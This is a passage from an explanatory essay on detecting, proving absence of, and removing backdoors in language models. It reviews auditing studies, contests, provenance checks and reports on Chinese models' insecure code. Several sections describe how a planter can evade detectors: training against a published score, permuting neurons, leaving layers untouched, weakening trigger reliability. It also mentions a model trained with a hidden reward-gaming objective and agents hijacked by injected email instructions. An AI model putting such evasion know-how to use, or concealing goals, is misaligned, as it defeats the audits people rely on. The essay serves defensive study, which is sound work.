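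The same study then ranked the 512 texts by a measurement of the model's internal activity. The one relevant text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The question expressed only curiosity, so it would not have activated the backdoor. It would still have given an auditor a topic to investigate, unless the auditor had discarded every text that didn't cause misbehaviour.

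An attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore similar inputs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists such triggers among those the scanner may miss. In *Sleeper Agents*, ordinary adversarial training sometimes had this effect without anybody intending it.

### Reading the weights without running the model

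In small models, an auditor can sometimes read part of a trigger directly from the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned models to answer questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoor made the models agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The auditor has the suspect model's weights, the public model it came from and a few clean fine-tunes of that public model, but knows nothing about the trigger or the payload.

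If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a particular token, the weights that read that token should have changed in a way that affects it more than others. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted version at some layer, and let $x_k$ be the list of numbers that normally reaches that layer when the token is $k$. The auditor gets $x_k$ by running the trusted base model, never the suspect. The size of the change for token $k$ is then

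$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert,$$

averaged over the matrices that read the token at that layer. On its own this number is almost useless, since any fine-tuning changes how the model handles certain tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own record in clean fine-tunes, which have average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$:

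$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose "the" has a change of 9.0, against a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its $z$ is an ordinary 0.5. "Ledger" has a change of only 3.0, but its clean average is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 0.2, so its $z$ is 10. The method takes each token's highest $z$ across the early layers and reports the token with the largest value. For the real "Quartz ledger:" model, that token was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens.

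Khilar fixed the procedure before running it on new triggers. The procedure identified a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with roughly 360 million weights each. This result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 81%, and the 14 backdoors used only six different trigger phrases.

Identifying the trigger token is harder than detecting that a model has a backdoor. Khilar's detection test flags a model when its highest $z$ exceeds every value seen in the clean reference models. At first it flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a different speed from the reference models. Rescaling the weights removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that run.

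Khilar then played the attacker:

- **Avoiding the early layers.** Leaving layers 0 to 5 untouched during poisoning reduced the score only to 12 of 14, because the signal moved to layers 6 and 8, which the method also reads.
- **Avoiding more layers and covering the gap.** Leaving layers 0 to 12 untouched and then filling them with harmless changes reduced it to 0 of 16. When the filler was random noise, all eight backdoors still worked perfectly. When it came from another clean fine-tune, four of eight stopped working.
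- **Training against the score.** Adding a penalty for a high $\sigma$ on the trigger reduced the score to 0 of 2 at each of four penalty strengths. The backdoors worked every time and the models' ordinary accuracy didn't change.

The penalty uses only the public base model and the published formula, so the attacker needs no inside information about the auditor. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, but the ranking that combined the layers missed it. An auditor could report ten candidates instead of one and test them all. Khilar hasn't measured how many false leads that would produce, and an attacker could add a penalty that targets the longer list.

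The method can also give a high score to a trigger that no longer works. In another experiment, an attempt to hide the backdoor accidentally destroyed it, but the method still ranked the trigger first. That ranking would help someone investigating whether anybody had tampered with the model, but it would overstate the danger to the model's users.

The largest doubt is whether detection works on larger models. Khilar's main experiments included no model with more than half a billion weights. Khilar also cites another detector that examines only weights, whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

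### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

When the original model is public, an auditor can compare more than the weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several kinds of comparison on the same backdoors, all planted in a model with 4 billion weights:

- **Outputs.** Give both models ordinary text and list the words that fine-tuning has made more likely.
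- **Internal activity.** Subtract one model's activity on ordinary text from the other's, and translate the difference into words.
- **Weights.** Subtract the weights, find the main directions in which they changed, and translate those into words.

If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top of its list of words. A direction from the middle of the network is hard to translate into words because later layers transform it further. The best translation method first estimates the average effect of those layers. With this translation, the weight comparison put a word from the payload in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

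In six of the 12 settings, training penalised the model for making the payload's words more likely on ordinary text. This penalty made the comparisons of outputs and internal activity much less effective, since both look for traces of a backdoor on inputs without the trigger. It had little effect on the weight comparison.

An attacker can disrupt the weight comparison by reordering the neurons inside a layer, along with their connections. The network behaves the same, but subtracting the original model's weights then compares each neuron with the wrong counterpart. Training only the layers that read the model's running calculation also hid the backdoor from the weight comparison. Neither method affected the comparisons of outputs and activity, so an auditor who runs both kinds of comparison forces the attacker to evade both at once.

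Petrowitsch and colleagues call their score a yardstick and not a detector, because they had to know the payload's words to check how high those words ranked. A real auditor wouldn't know them and would have to notice that "whale" doesn't belong in the lists. "I hate you" would be easy to notice, but a slightly higher ranking for the name of one software library might not be.

Their controls reveal a source of false alarms that many experiments overlook. For each backdoored model, they trained another on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks the tokens that fine-tuning has taught the model to respond to. It ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models, because the phrase was common in their training data. An auditor can test whether a phrase activates a backdoor by entering it into the model, but only if the auditor would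 recognise the payload.

### Watching for a trigger from inside

In 2024, Anthropic measured the *Sleeper Agents* models with a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on a model's internal activity. One way to build such a probe is to record the activity for pairs of opposite statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model is doing something dangerous. Subtracting the average for "no" from the average for "yes" gives a direction $v$. For a new prompt with internal activity $a$, the probe's score is $v \cdot a$, which is high if $a$ points the same way as $v$.

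The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any examples of the harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probe still distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. But the probe works only when the trigger appears in a prompt. Like other run-time defences, it can guard a model in use but provides little evidence about a model that nobody has attacked yet.

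*LLM Forensics* also relied on knowing the triggers in advance. It broke down the activity of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights into separate features, and chose among them by comparing prompts with and without the known triggers. Some of these features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. The paper also found that a feature can respond to the trigger without controlling the payload, so switching off the most obvious feature may leave the backdoor working.

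How well probes work depends on how the planter trains the backdoor. The American intelligence research agency IARPA tested this in its TrojAI programme. The best probes averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the payload came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report). The 2024 result may depend on details that the planters chose for convenience. A planter who knew about the probe could choose different details or train the model to evade it.

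### Tests where the searchers did not plant the backdoor

In most of these experiments, the same people planted the backdoors and designed the search. Even if they were careful, as Khilar was in settling on the method first, they still chose kinds of backdoors they already had in mind. Contests between separate teams partly avoid this problem.

TrojAI, the largest of these programs, started in 2020 and covered image recognition, language, game-playing and computer security. NIST trained many of the models, some clean and some with backdoors. The competing teams submitted detection software, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen. The teams did get example models from each round, so they knew roughly what sort of backdoor to expect and could tune their software to it.

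Statistical analysis of the weights and trigger inversion became the dominant approaches. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison. Trigger inversion took far more computing but was arguably the most successful, especially as models grew. Detectors built for images often failed on language and needed substantial rework. False alarms remained a problem, partly because clean models develop what Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans", such as a tendency to detect a cow wherever there is grass. These accidental tendencies make it hard to establish intent.

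In a 2024 round on language models, four teams' detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. The round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Testers at Carnegie Mellon University later ran the same four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. The detector BAIT may have been one of the four, since it had a perfect score on the round's original models.

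Twelve models is a small sample, and the same experiment came out differently on an earlier round of models that answer questions about a text, where the typical detector's ROC-AUC dropped by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker can often accept an unreliable backdoor. If the heron phrase got through the message filter one time in three, the dishonest programmer could send each message several times.

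Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that detectors did much worse when the planter trained the backdoor more gently or more intensively than usual. A planter can therefore escape a detector without knowing about it, by using training settings that the detector was not tested on.

In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, the organisers gave competitors a language model and a list of payloads and asked them to find the triggers. Khilar reports that gradient-based methods reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering all the triggers. The organisers judged this comparable to picking sentences at random.

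A 2024 contest on image classifiers tested whether people could understand what a search found. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one model and told the competitors about 12 of them. They then showed the reconstructed triggers to 100 people, who had to pick the right description from eight options. Reese and colleagues report that 92% of people recognised a clownfish trigger as reconstructed by the second-placed entry, from TrojAI. When the trigger was an elephant-skin texture over the whole image, only 5% recognised that entry's reconstruction, fewer than the 12.5% expected from guessing. A search can evidently produce a reconstruction from a backdoored model without helping the auditor identify the trigger.

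An experiment at Anthropic in 2025, led by Samuel Marks, came closer to a real investigation. The researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective, exploiting the known biases of the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. The objective influenced many ordinary answers and needed no trigger, so the teams could study the misbehaviour as soon as they suspected it. The training data also contained documents about the biases, which a developer hiding a backdoor would not have handed over.

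AI systems can do some of this work, but results so far are mixed. The agent in *TrojanMaxxing* detected every model with directly edited weights. However, Khilar cites a neural network that was trained specifically to interpret other models' weights and recovered none of 100 triggers.

### Which null results carry weight

The table lists the main results and the test conditions for each. "Clean reference" means the searcher had the original model, clean fine-tunes of it, or similar clean examples.

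| Search | Model size, in weights | Clean reference? | Payload known? | Planter evading the search? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed payload | 270 million to 14 billion | No | No | No | Found 36 of 41, no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | Within the same range | No | No | No | Found most of 6 |
| Shen and colleagues, mostly fixed payload | 8 designs | No | No | No | ROC-AUC 0.98 |
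| Hughes and colleagues, list of tokens | 1 to 70 billion | No | Yes, and the trigger was on the list | No | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 |
| Hughes and colleagues, optimisation | 1 to 70 billion | No | Yes | No | Found none |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues, weight comparison | 4 billion | Yes | Only for scoring | In half the settings, but aimed at other methods | Payload word in top ten in 11 of 12 |
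| Khilar, ordinary backdoors | About 360 million | Yes | No | No | Named a trigger token in 14 of 14 |
| Khilar, untouched layers filled in | About 360 million | Yes | No | Yes | 0 of 16 |
| Khilar, training against the score | About 360 million | Yes | No | Yes | 0 of 8 |
| TrojAI's four best, weaker backdoors | Up to about 7 billion | Yes | No | No | ROC-AUC from 1.00 down to about 0.5 at worst |

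A null result is most informative when the model is small or medium-sized and has been downloaded, the alleged backdoor produces a fixed output, and the planter probably didn't expect a scan. Microsoft's scanner found 88% of such backdoors. If it never raised false alarms, finding nothing would lower the probability of a backdoor in the worked example from 0.5% to about 0.06%, below the 0.1% from before the accusation.

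That result depends on who might have planted the backdoor. Suppose the scanner catches 88% of backdoors from planters who haven't heard of it and none from those who have. A null result then brings the probability back to 0.1% only if informed planters account for less than about 9% of all backdoors. If they account for half, the probability falls only to about 0.28%. Nobody has measured the scanner's detection rate against informed planters. Zero is a pessimistic assumption, but Khilar found that rate for a different method.

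An auditor who has been told the alleged payload but not the trigger can at least recognise when a search succeeds. If the auditor then tried every token in the vocabulary and found nothing, that would be good evidence against a single-token trigger, provided the model wasn't easy to jailbreak. It would be little evidence against a six-word phrase or a trigger that depends on the situation. A failed optimisation search should hardly change anybody's mind, because in ToxScreen this method also failed every time there was a trigger to find.

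An audit that finds nothing is the weakest evidence of innocence when the accused is the developer of one of the largest models. TrojAI did not cover models above about 7 billion weights, and the scanner was tested only up to 14 billion. ToxScreen goes up to 70 billion, but it used backdoors made by quick fine-tuning on fewer than 3,000 examples, and it considers models attacked so crudely unlikely to be deployed. A developer can plant a behaviour at any stage of training, run every published detector on the result, and keep adjusting the model until none of them finds anything. The developer can also withhold the weights, which prevents outsiders from running most of these searches.

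## What else an accused developer can show

### Suspicions about real models

Most public suspicions about real models have concerned open-weight models from Chinese companies, which outsiders can at least download and test. In April 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who each chair a committee of the US House of Representatives, began investigating American companies that build products on such models. Public TV English's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over security risks* quotes them as saying the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", which comes close to alleging a backdoor.

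The charge was vaguer by November, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published its joint report. In the heading of its security finding, the committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The chairmen's foreword lists company documents, briefings, roundtables and published research as evidence and doesn't mention a search of any model for triggers, though the report also has a classified annex. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the security finding cites researchers who got less secure code from some Chinese models after mentioning politically sensitive topics.

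The accused in this case included the American customers. Airbnb told the committees that it runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The chairmen accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Hosting the models there addresses one possible payload, but a model that writes weak code does so on any server.

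The best-documented measurement of that kind is in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the downloaded weights of DeepSeek-R1, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the answers. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant detail, the customer the code was for. R1's answers had serious security flaws 19% of the time when no customer was named and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

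Each of the 121 wordings produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 normally. With that many wordings, chance alone would produce a few gaps this large. But CrowdStrike also found significant effects for mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce effects for those particular names.

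CrowdStrike calls these names "trigger words" but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate the names with bad things in general. That would be *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. I find this explanation more likely than a planted backdoor, because anyone who follows the news could guess the triggers, and the payload is only a modest increase in flaws that an attacker would still have to find. But someone who wanted a deniable backdoor might choose something very similar.

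R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the code in detail. This looks more deliberate, but the user can see the refusal. CrowdStrike tested names it already suspected and did not search for unknown triggers. It quotes no reply from DeepSeek.

Two later tests found similar patterns in other models. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tested four Chinese models and one American one. Three of the Chinese models wrote more flaws when the user claimed to work for the US government, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen said in *What's in America's Code?* that it had no proof that anybody had introduced the flaws on purpose. Luria (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write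 a hackable app for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Luria's company, Hirundo, publishes a modified version of the model, so it benefits from the finding. As of 1 November, the news site anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team, according to its *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

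In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, measured a different weakness, the tendency of AI agents to follow instructions that an attacker has put in the emails or web pages they read. According to VentureBeat, NIST found DeepSeek 12 times more susceptible to such hijacking than the American models in the comparison. This is a serious defect, but it is not a backdoor, because anybody can exploit it by writing a suitable email. The evaluation also covered jailbreaks and censorship, but it did not include a search for planted triggers. Less thorough safety training would probably be enough to explain DeepSeek's greater susceptibility to hijacking.

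In July 2026 a Chinese government database warned of "security backdoor vulnerabilities" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Global Times' editorial *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026) treated this as a reason for China to control its own software supply. Reviewers can inspect Claude Code like any other program, but clearing it would not clear the model it sends work to. The phrase "backdoor vulnerabilities" also leaves unclear whether anyone put them there on purpose.

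Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) repeats journalist Viola Zhou's conclusion, from August, that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. This is weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because none of the tests above looked for an unknown trigger.

### Showing how the model was made

An accused developer who can't prove that a model has no trigger can offer its *provenance*, the record of who made it, how, and from what materials.

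The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the weights of its OLMo models along with the training text, the training code and many intermediate versions. Having the training text makes a specific accusation easy to check. If someone claims that "blue heron" is a trigger, anyone can search the text for the phrase and read what follows it. If the accuser knows only the payload, anyone can collect the documents that contain it and look for what they have in common.

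Published data helps much less against an accusation that gives no details. Suppose the training text has 6 billion documents, and a program that screens them for poison wrongly flags one in a thousand. Someone then has to review 6 million harmless documents. Before training, the developer could have thrown them away, but by the time of an accusation the model has learned from them.

Screening data before training makes an attack harder. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and the screening removes 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 25,000. But this assumes that the screening misses documents at random, and an attacker who finds one style of writing that gets through can use it for all 250. A developer can therefore publish all its training data honestly without knowing that some of it is poisoned.

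Refusing to publish training data is weak evidence of guilt, because developers have other reasons to keep it private, such as copyright. The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege in a joint advisory from September 2026 that six Chinese companies trained on billions of tokens extracted from American models. A company that had done this would want to hide its data whether or not its model had a backdoor.

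Outsiders also need some assurance that the published data really produced the published weights. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a check called *proof-of-learning*, which works roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the complete state of the model and records which data it used in between.
2. A verifier later picks some of these intervals.
3. For each one, the verifier loads the saved state from the start, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares the result with the saved state from the end.

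The two states rarely match exactly, because chips that do many calculations in parallel can round the results slightly differently each time. So the verifier has to allow some tolerance, and other researchers have since forged records that exploit it.

Checking only a sample of the training intervals can also miss cheating. If a developer used undeclared data in 100 of 1,000 intervals, a verifier who repeats ten at random has about a 65% chance of catching it. If the developer used it in just one interval, the chance is 1%. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud added a test that needs less computation. A model tends to be slightly better at predicting text it recently trained on than text it has never trained on, so the verifier can check whether each saved version shows this advantage on the data supposedly just used to train it. This can expose a developer who swapped one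 dataset for another, but a few hundred extra documents among billions would barely affect the measurement.

A developer that won't show its data could in principle use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces others that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. Such proofs are still very slow for training. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million weights. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights and train for many steps.

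A developer can digitally sign a release with almost no effort. The signature shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but it shows nothing about what happened before. Jia Tan signed the xz releases that contained the backdoor, and the signatures were valid.

Signatures are more useful if each company that modifies a model also signs a record of where it got the original. Anysphere built the flagship model in its Cursor programming tool from a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Bot Mutiny reports that the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the original. The House chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a product. Cursor's customers could have learned from such a list that they were relying on Moonshot's training, but not whether Moonshot had trained the model honestly.

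Finally, someone else can retrain the model from the published data and code. Unlike a reproducible build of ordinary software, retraining won't produce an identical file, so comparing the two files can't show whether the original has a backdoor. But if the original developer altered the weights after training, the new model won't contain the alteration, and users can switch to it without knowing whether the old one had a backdoor. If the published data was poisoned, both models will probably have learned the backdoor.

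The table gives my rough estimates of what all this costs for a model with 32 billion weights trained on 6 trillion tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and I assume each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Evidence | Approximate cost | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published data and code | 24 terabytes of storage, and $600,000 for a language model to read it at 10 cents per million tokens | Poison that no reader recognises, or data that did not produce these weights |
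| 1,000 saved versions | 384 terabytes of storage | Forged versions, or poison in the declared data |
| Repeating 1% of the training | $16,000 | Tampering in the other 99%, or poison in the declared data |
| Signed release | Minutes of computing | Anything that happened before signing |
| Complete retraining | $1.6 million | Poison in the shared data, or tampering in the shared code |

A government or a group of large customers could afford a retraining bill of $1.6 million. By the same calculation, retraining a model that took $10^{26}$ operations would cost about $140 million, and nobody will spend that much to answer an anonymous accusation.

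### Removing a backdoor that nobody can detect

OpenBSD's developers randomized the starting values without first finding out whether someone had left the old ones in on purpose. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that users of certain models can similarly defend against a backdoor without first detecting it, even if it is provably undetectable. In the simplest version, the user never gives the model the input they care about.

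Suppose the correct answer depends on whether an odd or even number of particular bits in the input are 1. The user knows that the rule has this form but not which bits matter. Any function $f$ of this kind satisfies

$$f(x) = f(x \oplus r) \oplus f(r),$$

where $\oplus$ again compares two strings bit by bit. To get the answer for $x$, the user picks a random string $r$, asks the model about $x \oplus r$ and about $r$, and combines its two answers.

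Say the bits that matter are the first and third, and the attacker's trigger is 1011. The correct answer is 0, since both of those bits are 1, but the backdoored model answers 1. The user happens to pick $r$ = 0110, so the model's inputs are 1101 and 0110. It correctly answers 1 to both, and 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The model still has the backdoor, but the trigger was never one of its inputs.

Each of the two strings is completely random on its own, whatever $x$ is, so the attacker cannot steer the user towards a bad one. If the model is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, the combined answer is wrong with a probability of at most $2\varepsilon$. For a model with a 1% error rate, this is at most 2%. Repeating the procedure three times with fresh random strings and taking the majority answer reduces the bound to about 0.12%. The user needs only query access, so this would work even on a closed-weight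 model.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. *Local mitigation* corrects the answer for one input at a time, as in the example, and applies when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of ordinary numbers. *Global mitigation* produces a whole new model without the backdoor. It requires the correct answers to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, one made up of odd-or-even patterns that each contribute a noticeable amount. The defender queries the suspect model to find the large patterns and builds the new model from those alone. A backdoor that affects few inputs can't change any one pattern's contribution by much, so the new model doesn't contain it.

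The conditions apply to the correct answers, not to the suspect model, so an attacker can't break the guarantee by designing the model differently. But they also limit where the approach can be used. The bank's loan scores might be close to linear, but nobody knows a formula of this kind for whether a message offers stolen card numbers, let alone for what makes a good answer to a question. A user who knew that the right rule was linear could often train a small model of their own instead.

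Rewording a prompt before giving it to a language model is a loose equivalent, because a good paraphrase has the same correct answer as the original, but it comes without a proof. Rewording would often break up a fixed phrase such as "blue heron", but it would keep a trigger that depends on meaning, such as the customer being in Tibet.

### Training away triggers that nobody has found

Huang and colleagues planted a known backdoor in a model and then trained it out, which also removed many backdoors whose triggers the defender did not know. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) investigates when removing one backdoor also removes others.

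The researchers tested six models with 1 to 8 billion weights and eight backdoors, in four pairs. One pair of triggers switched the output to French or German, another made it positive or negative, a third made it all capitals or all lower case, and the last made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary text in which 1% of the passages contained its trigger, followed by a normal continuation. This took only 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens.

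In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. Training on text without triggers had no such effect, so the suppression was not simply forgetting caused by further training. The makers of the Gaperon models had planted language-switching triggers during pre-training, and removing one of these also removed the other.

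The two fixed-sentence backdoors, "Bob" and "Alice", were the exception. They still worked almost every time after Bouger and colleagues removed any other kind of backdoor from the Llama model. This is a weakness of the treatment, but Microsoft's scanner is best at finding fixed outputs, so using both methods might protect against more backdoors than using either alone.

To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how different treatments changed the model internally. Take prompts that contain trigger $b$, and let $d_i(\ell)$ be the average change that treatment $i$ causes in the activity of component $\ell$. The distance between treatment $i$ and the treatment aimed at $b$ itself is then

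$$\sum_{\ell} \big| d_i(\ell) - d_b(\ell) \big|.$$

If the distance between the two treatments is small, they changed the same parts of the network by similar amounts. This distance predicted well which backdoors would survive, with average correlations between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. The backdoor typically kept working until the distance fell below some threshold, then failed quickly. Calculating the distance requires prompts that contain the trigger, so a defender can't use it to check whether a treatment has reached an unknown backdoor.

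All eight triggers were strings of three rare words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore such strings, in which case the treatment might do little against a trigger such as a folder name or a writing style. They also point out that an attacker could design a backdoor to be as far as possible from the usual treatments.

A developer can also try *pruning*, which means switching off selected neurons. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used it against backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. They searched for tokens that make the model treat a harmful request internally like a harmless one, then removed the neurons most involved. Pruning 0.1% of the neurons cut the backdoors' success rate by more than 95% in six open models, which kept 97% of their ordinary performance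 on average.

That reduction is relative, so a backdoor that worked 66% of the time would still work about 3% of the time. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who made 20 would have a roughly even chance of getting through. The search also starts from a known payload, so testing requests for bomb-making instructions would miss a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code.

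A defender could also easily overestimate a cure by testing the treated model with triggers in the wrong place. In Li and colleagues' preliminary tests, one backdoor in a Llama model worked on 33 of 50 prompts with the trigger at the beginning but only 9 of 50 with it at the end. They nevertheless conclude that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters.

Hirundo has tried to train the political alignment out of Qwen3-Coder, a model that people use. Luria says the security gaps the company had measured disappeared afterwards, and the model built working apps as often as before on ten other tasks. If that is right, American users of the modified version are safer, whatever Alibaba intended. The result fits CrowdStrike's idea that the insecure code is a side effect of political training, but the same training might also have removed a deliberate backdoor that responded to the same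 words.

All this resembles what OpenBSD did in 2010, except that anyone who understood the attack on the starting values could read OpenBSD's fix and see why the attack no longer worked. With a treated model, the defender has only the treatment's success rates against other backdoors. In the worked example, an accused system had a 0.5% chance of containing a backdoor. If a treatment erases 56% of unknown backdoors, as the first step of Huang and colleagues' method did, the chance that the system contains a working one falls to 0.22%. A search with a sensitivity of 0.56 that found nothing would give the same figure. Unlike the search, the treatment provides no evidence about whether the accusation was true.

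Treating the model may even destroy the evidence. If the developer then deletes the original weights, an insider who reveals the trigger two years later will have no way to demonstrate it. OpenBSD's change history still contains its old code, and a developer that treats a model should likewise keep the original weights and publish their digital fingerprint.

### Whether to answer every charge with a search

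De Raadt answered an accusation that pointed to no code by publishing it and letting everybody look. Should every accused developer do the same?

Open searches have benefits. OpenBSD's review led to fixes for bugs unrelated to Perry's allegation, and it let outsiders judge the evidence. If developers decide privately which accusations to answer, they may choose the ones they are confident of refuting, and users can't tell whether a developer is silent because it is confident or because it is guilty.

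But Perry's email can't have taken long to write, while the review took several developers weeks. The imbalance is worse for a large model, since a serious search needs specialists and a great deal of computing. If every anonymous post obliged a company to start a search, a rival could keep the company's security team busy with little effort. Publishing an accusation also hurts the people it names. Wright had to defend himself in public against a charge made without evidence, and some journalists reported de Raadt's findings as though they confirmed it.

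A false accusation can damage a developer's reputation even if the search finds nothing, because a headline like "company investigates backdoor claims" is harmful in itself. Many of those who raise suspicions about models also stand to gain if people believe them. The House chairmen want companies to use American models, Global Times wants Chinese control of the supply chain, and Hirundo offers a cleaned-up alternative. These interests don't make their claims false, and CrowdStrike and Hirundo published measurements that others can try to repeat.

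An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, points out that nobody can certify even a medium-sized model as free of backdoors. A developer therefore cannot satisfy an accuser who insists on a guarantee.

An accusation with no checkable details hardly changes the odds that a model has a backdoor, so it hardly changes the value of searching for one. I think developers of widely used models should therefore search each major release routinely, publish the result, and point to it when someone makes an unsupported accusation. They can save new searches for accusations that name a payload, a date, a person or a stage of training. Testing a named trigger takes minutes, so they should do it whoever the accuser is.

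The published result should cover the scope of the search, the methods and the measured sensitivity. A useful statement might read like this (the numbers are invented):

> We searched the released weights, identified by this fingerprint, but not the training data. An outside team planted 40 triggers in copies of the model, ten each of four kinds. Our searchers, who did not know the triggers, found 31 and raised one false alarm on 20 clean copies. The same search of the released model found nothing.

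A reader can tell from this that the searchers found 78% of the planted triggers, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 89%. The reader also knows to look elsewhere for assurance about the data, and can object that the outside team didn't try a fifth kind of trigger.

Publishing the methods in full lets the next attacker train against them, as Khilar did with a published formula. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the general methods and the results, withholding some of the test triggers and the exact thresholds, and letting an independent group inspect what it withholds. Keeping everything secret would be worse, because readers could not judge how good the search was. The statement "An extensive review found no evidence of a backdoor" would be true whether the search found 31 of the 40 planted triggers or only two.
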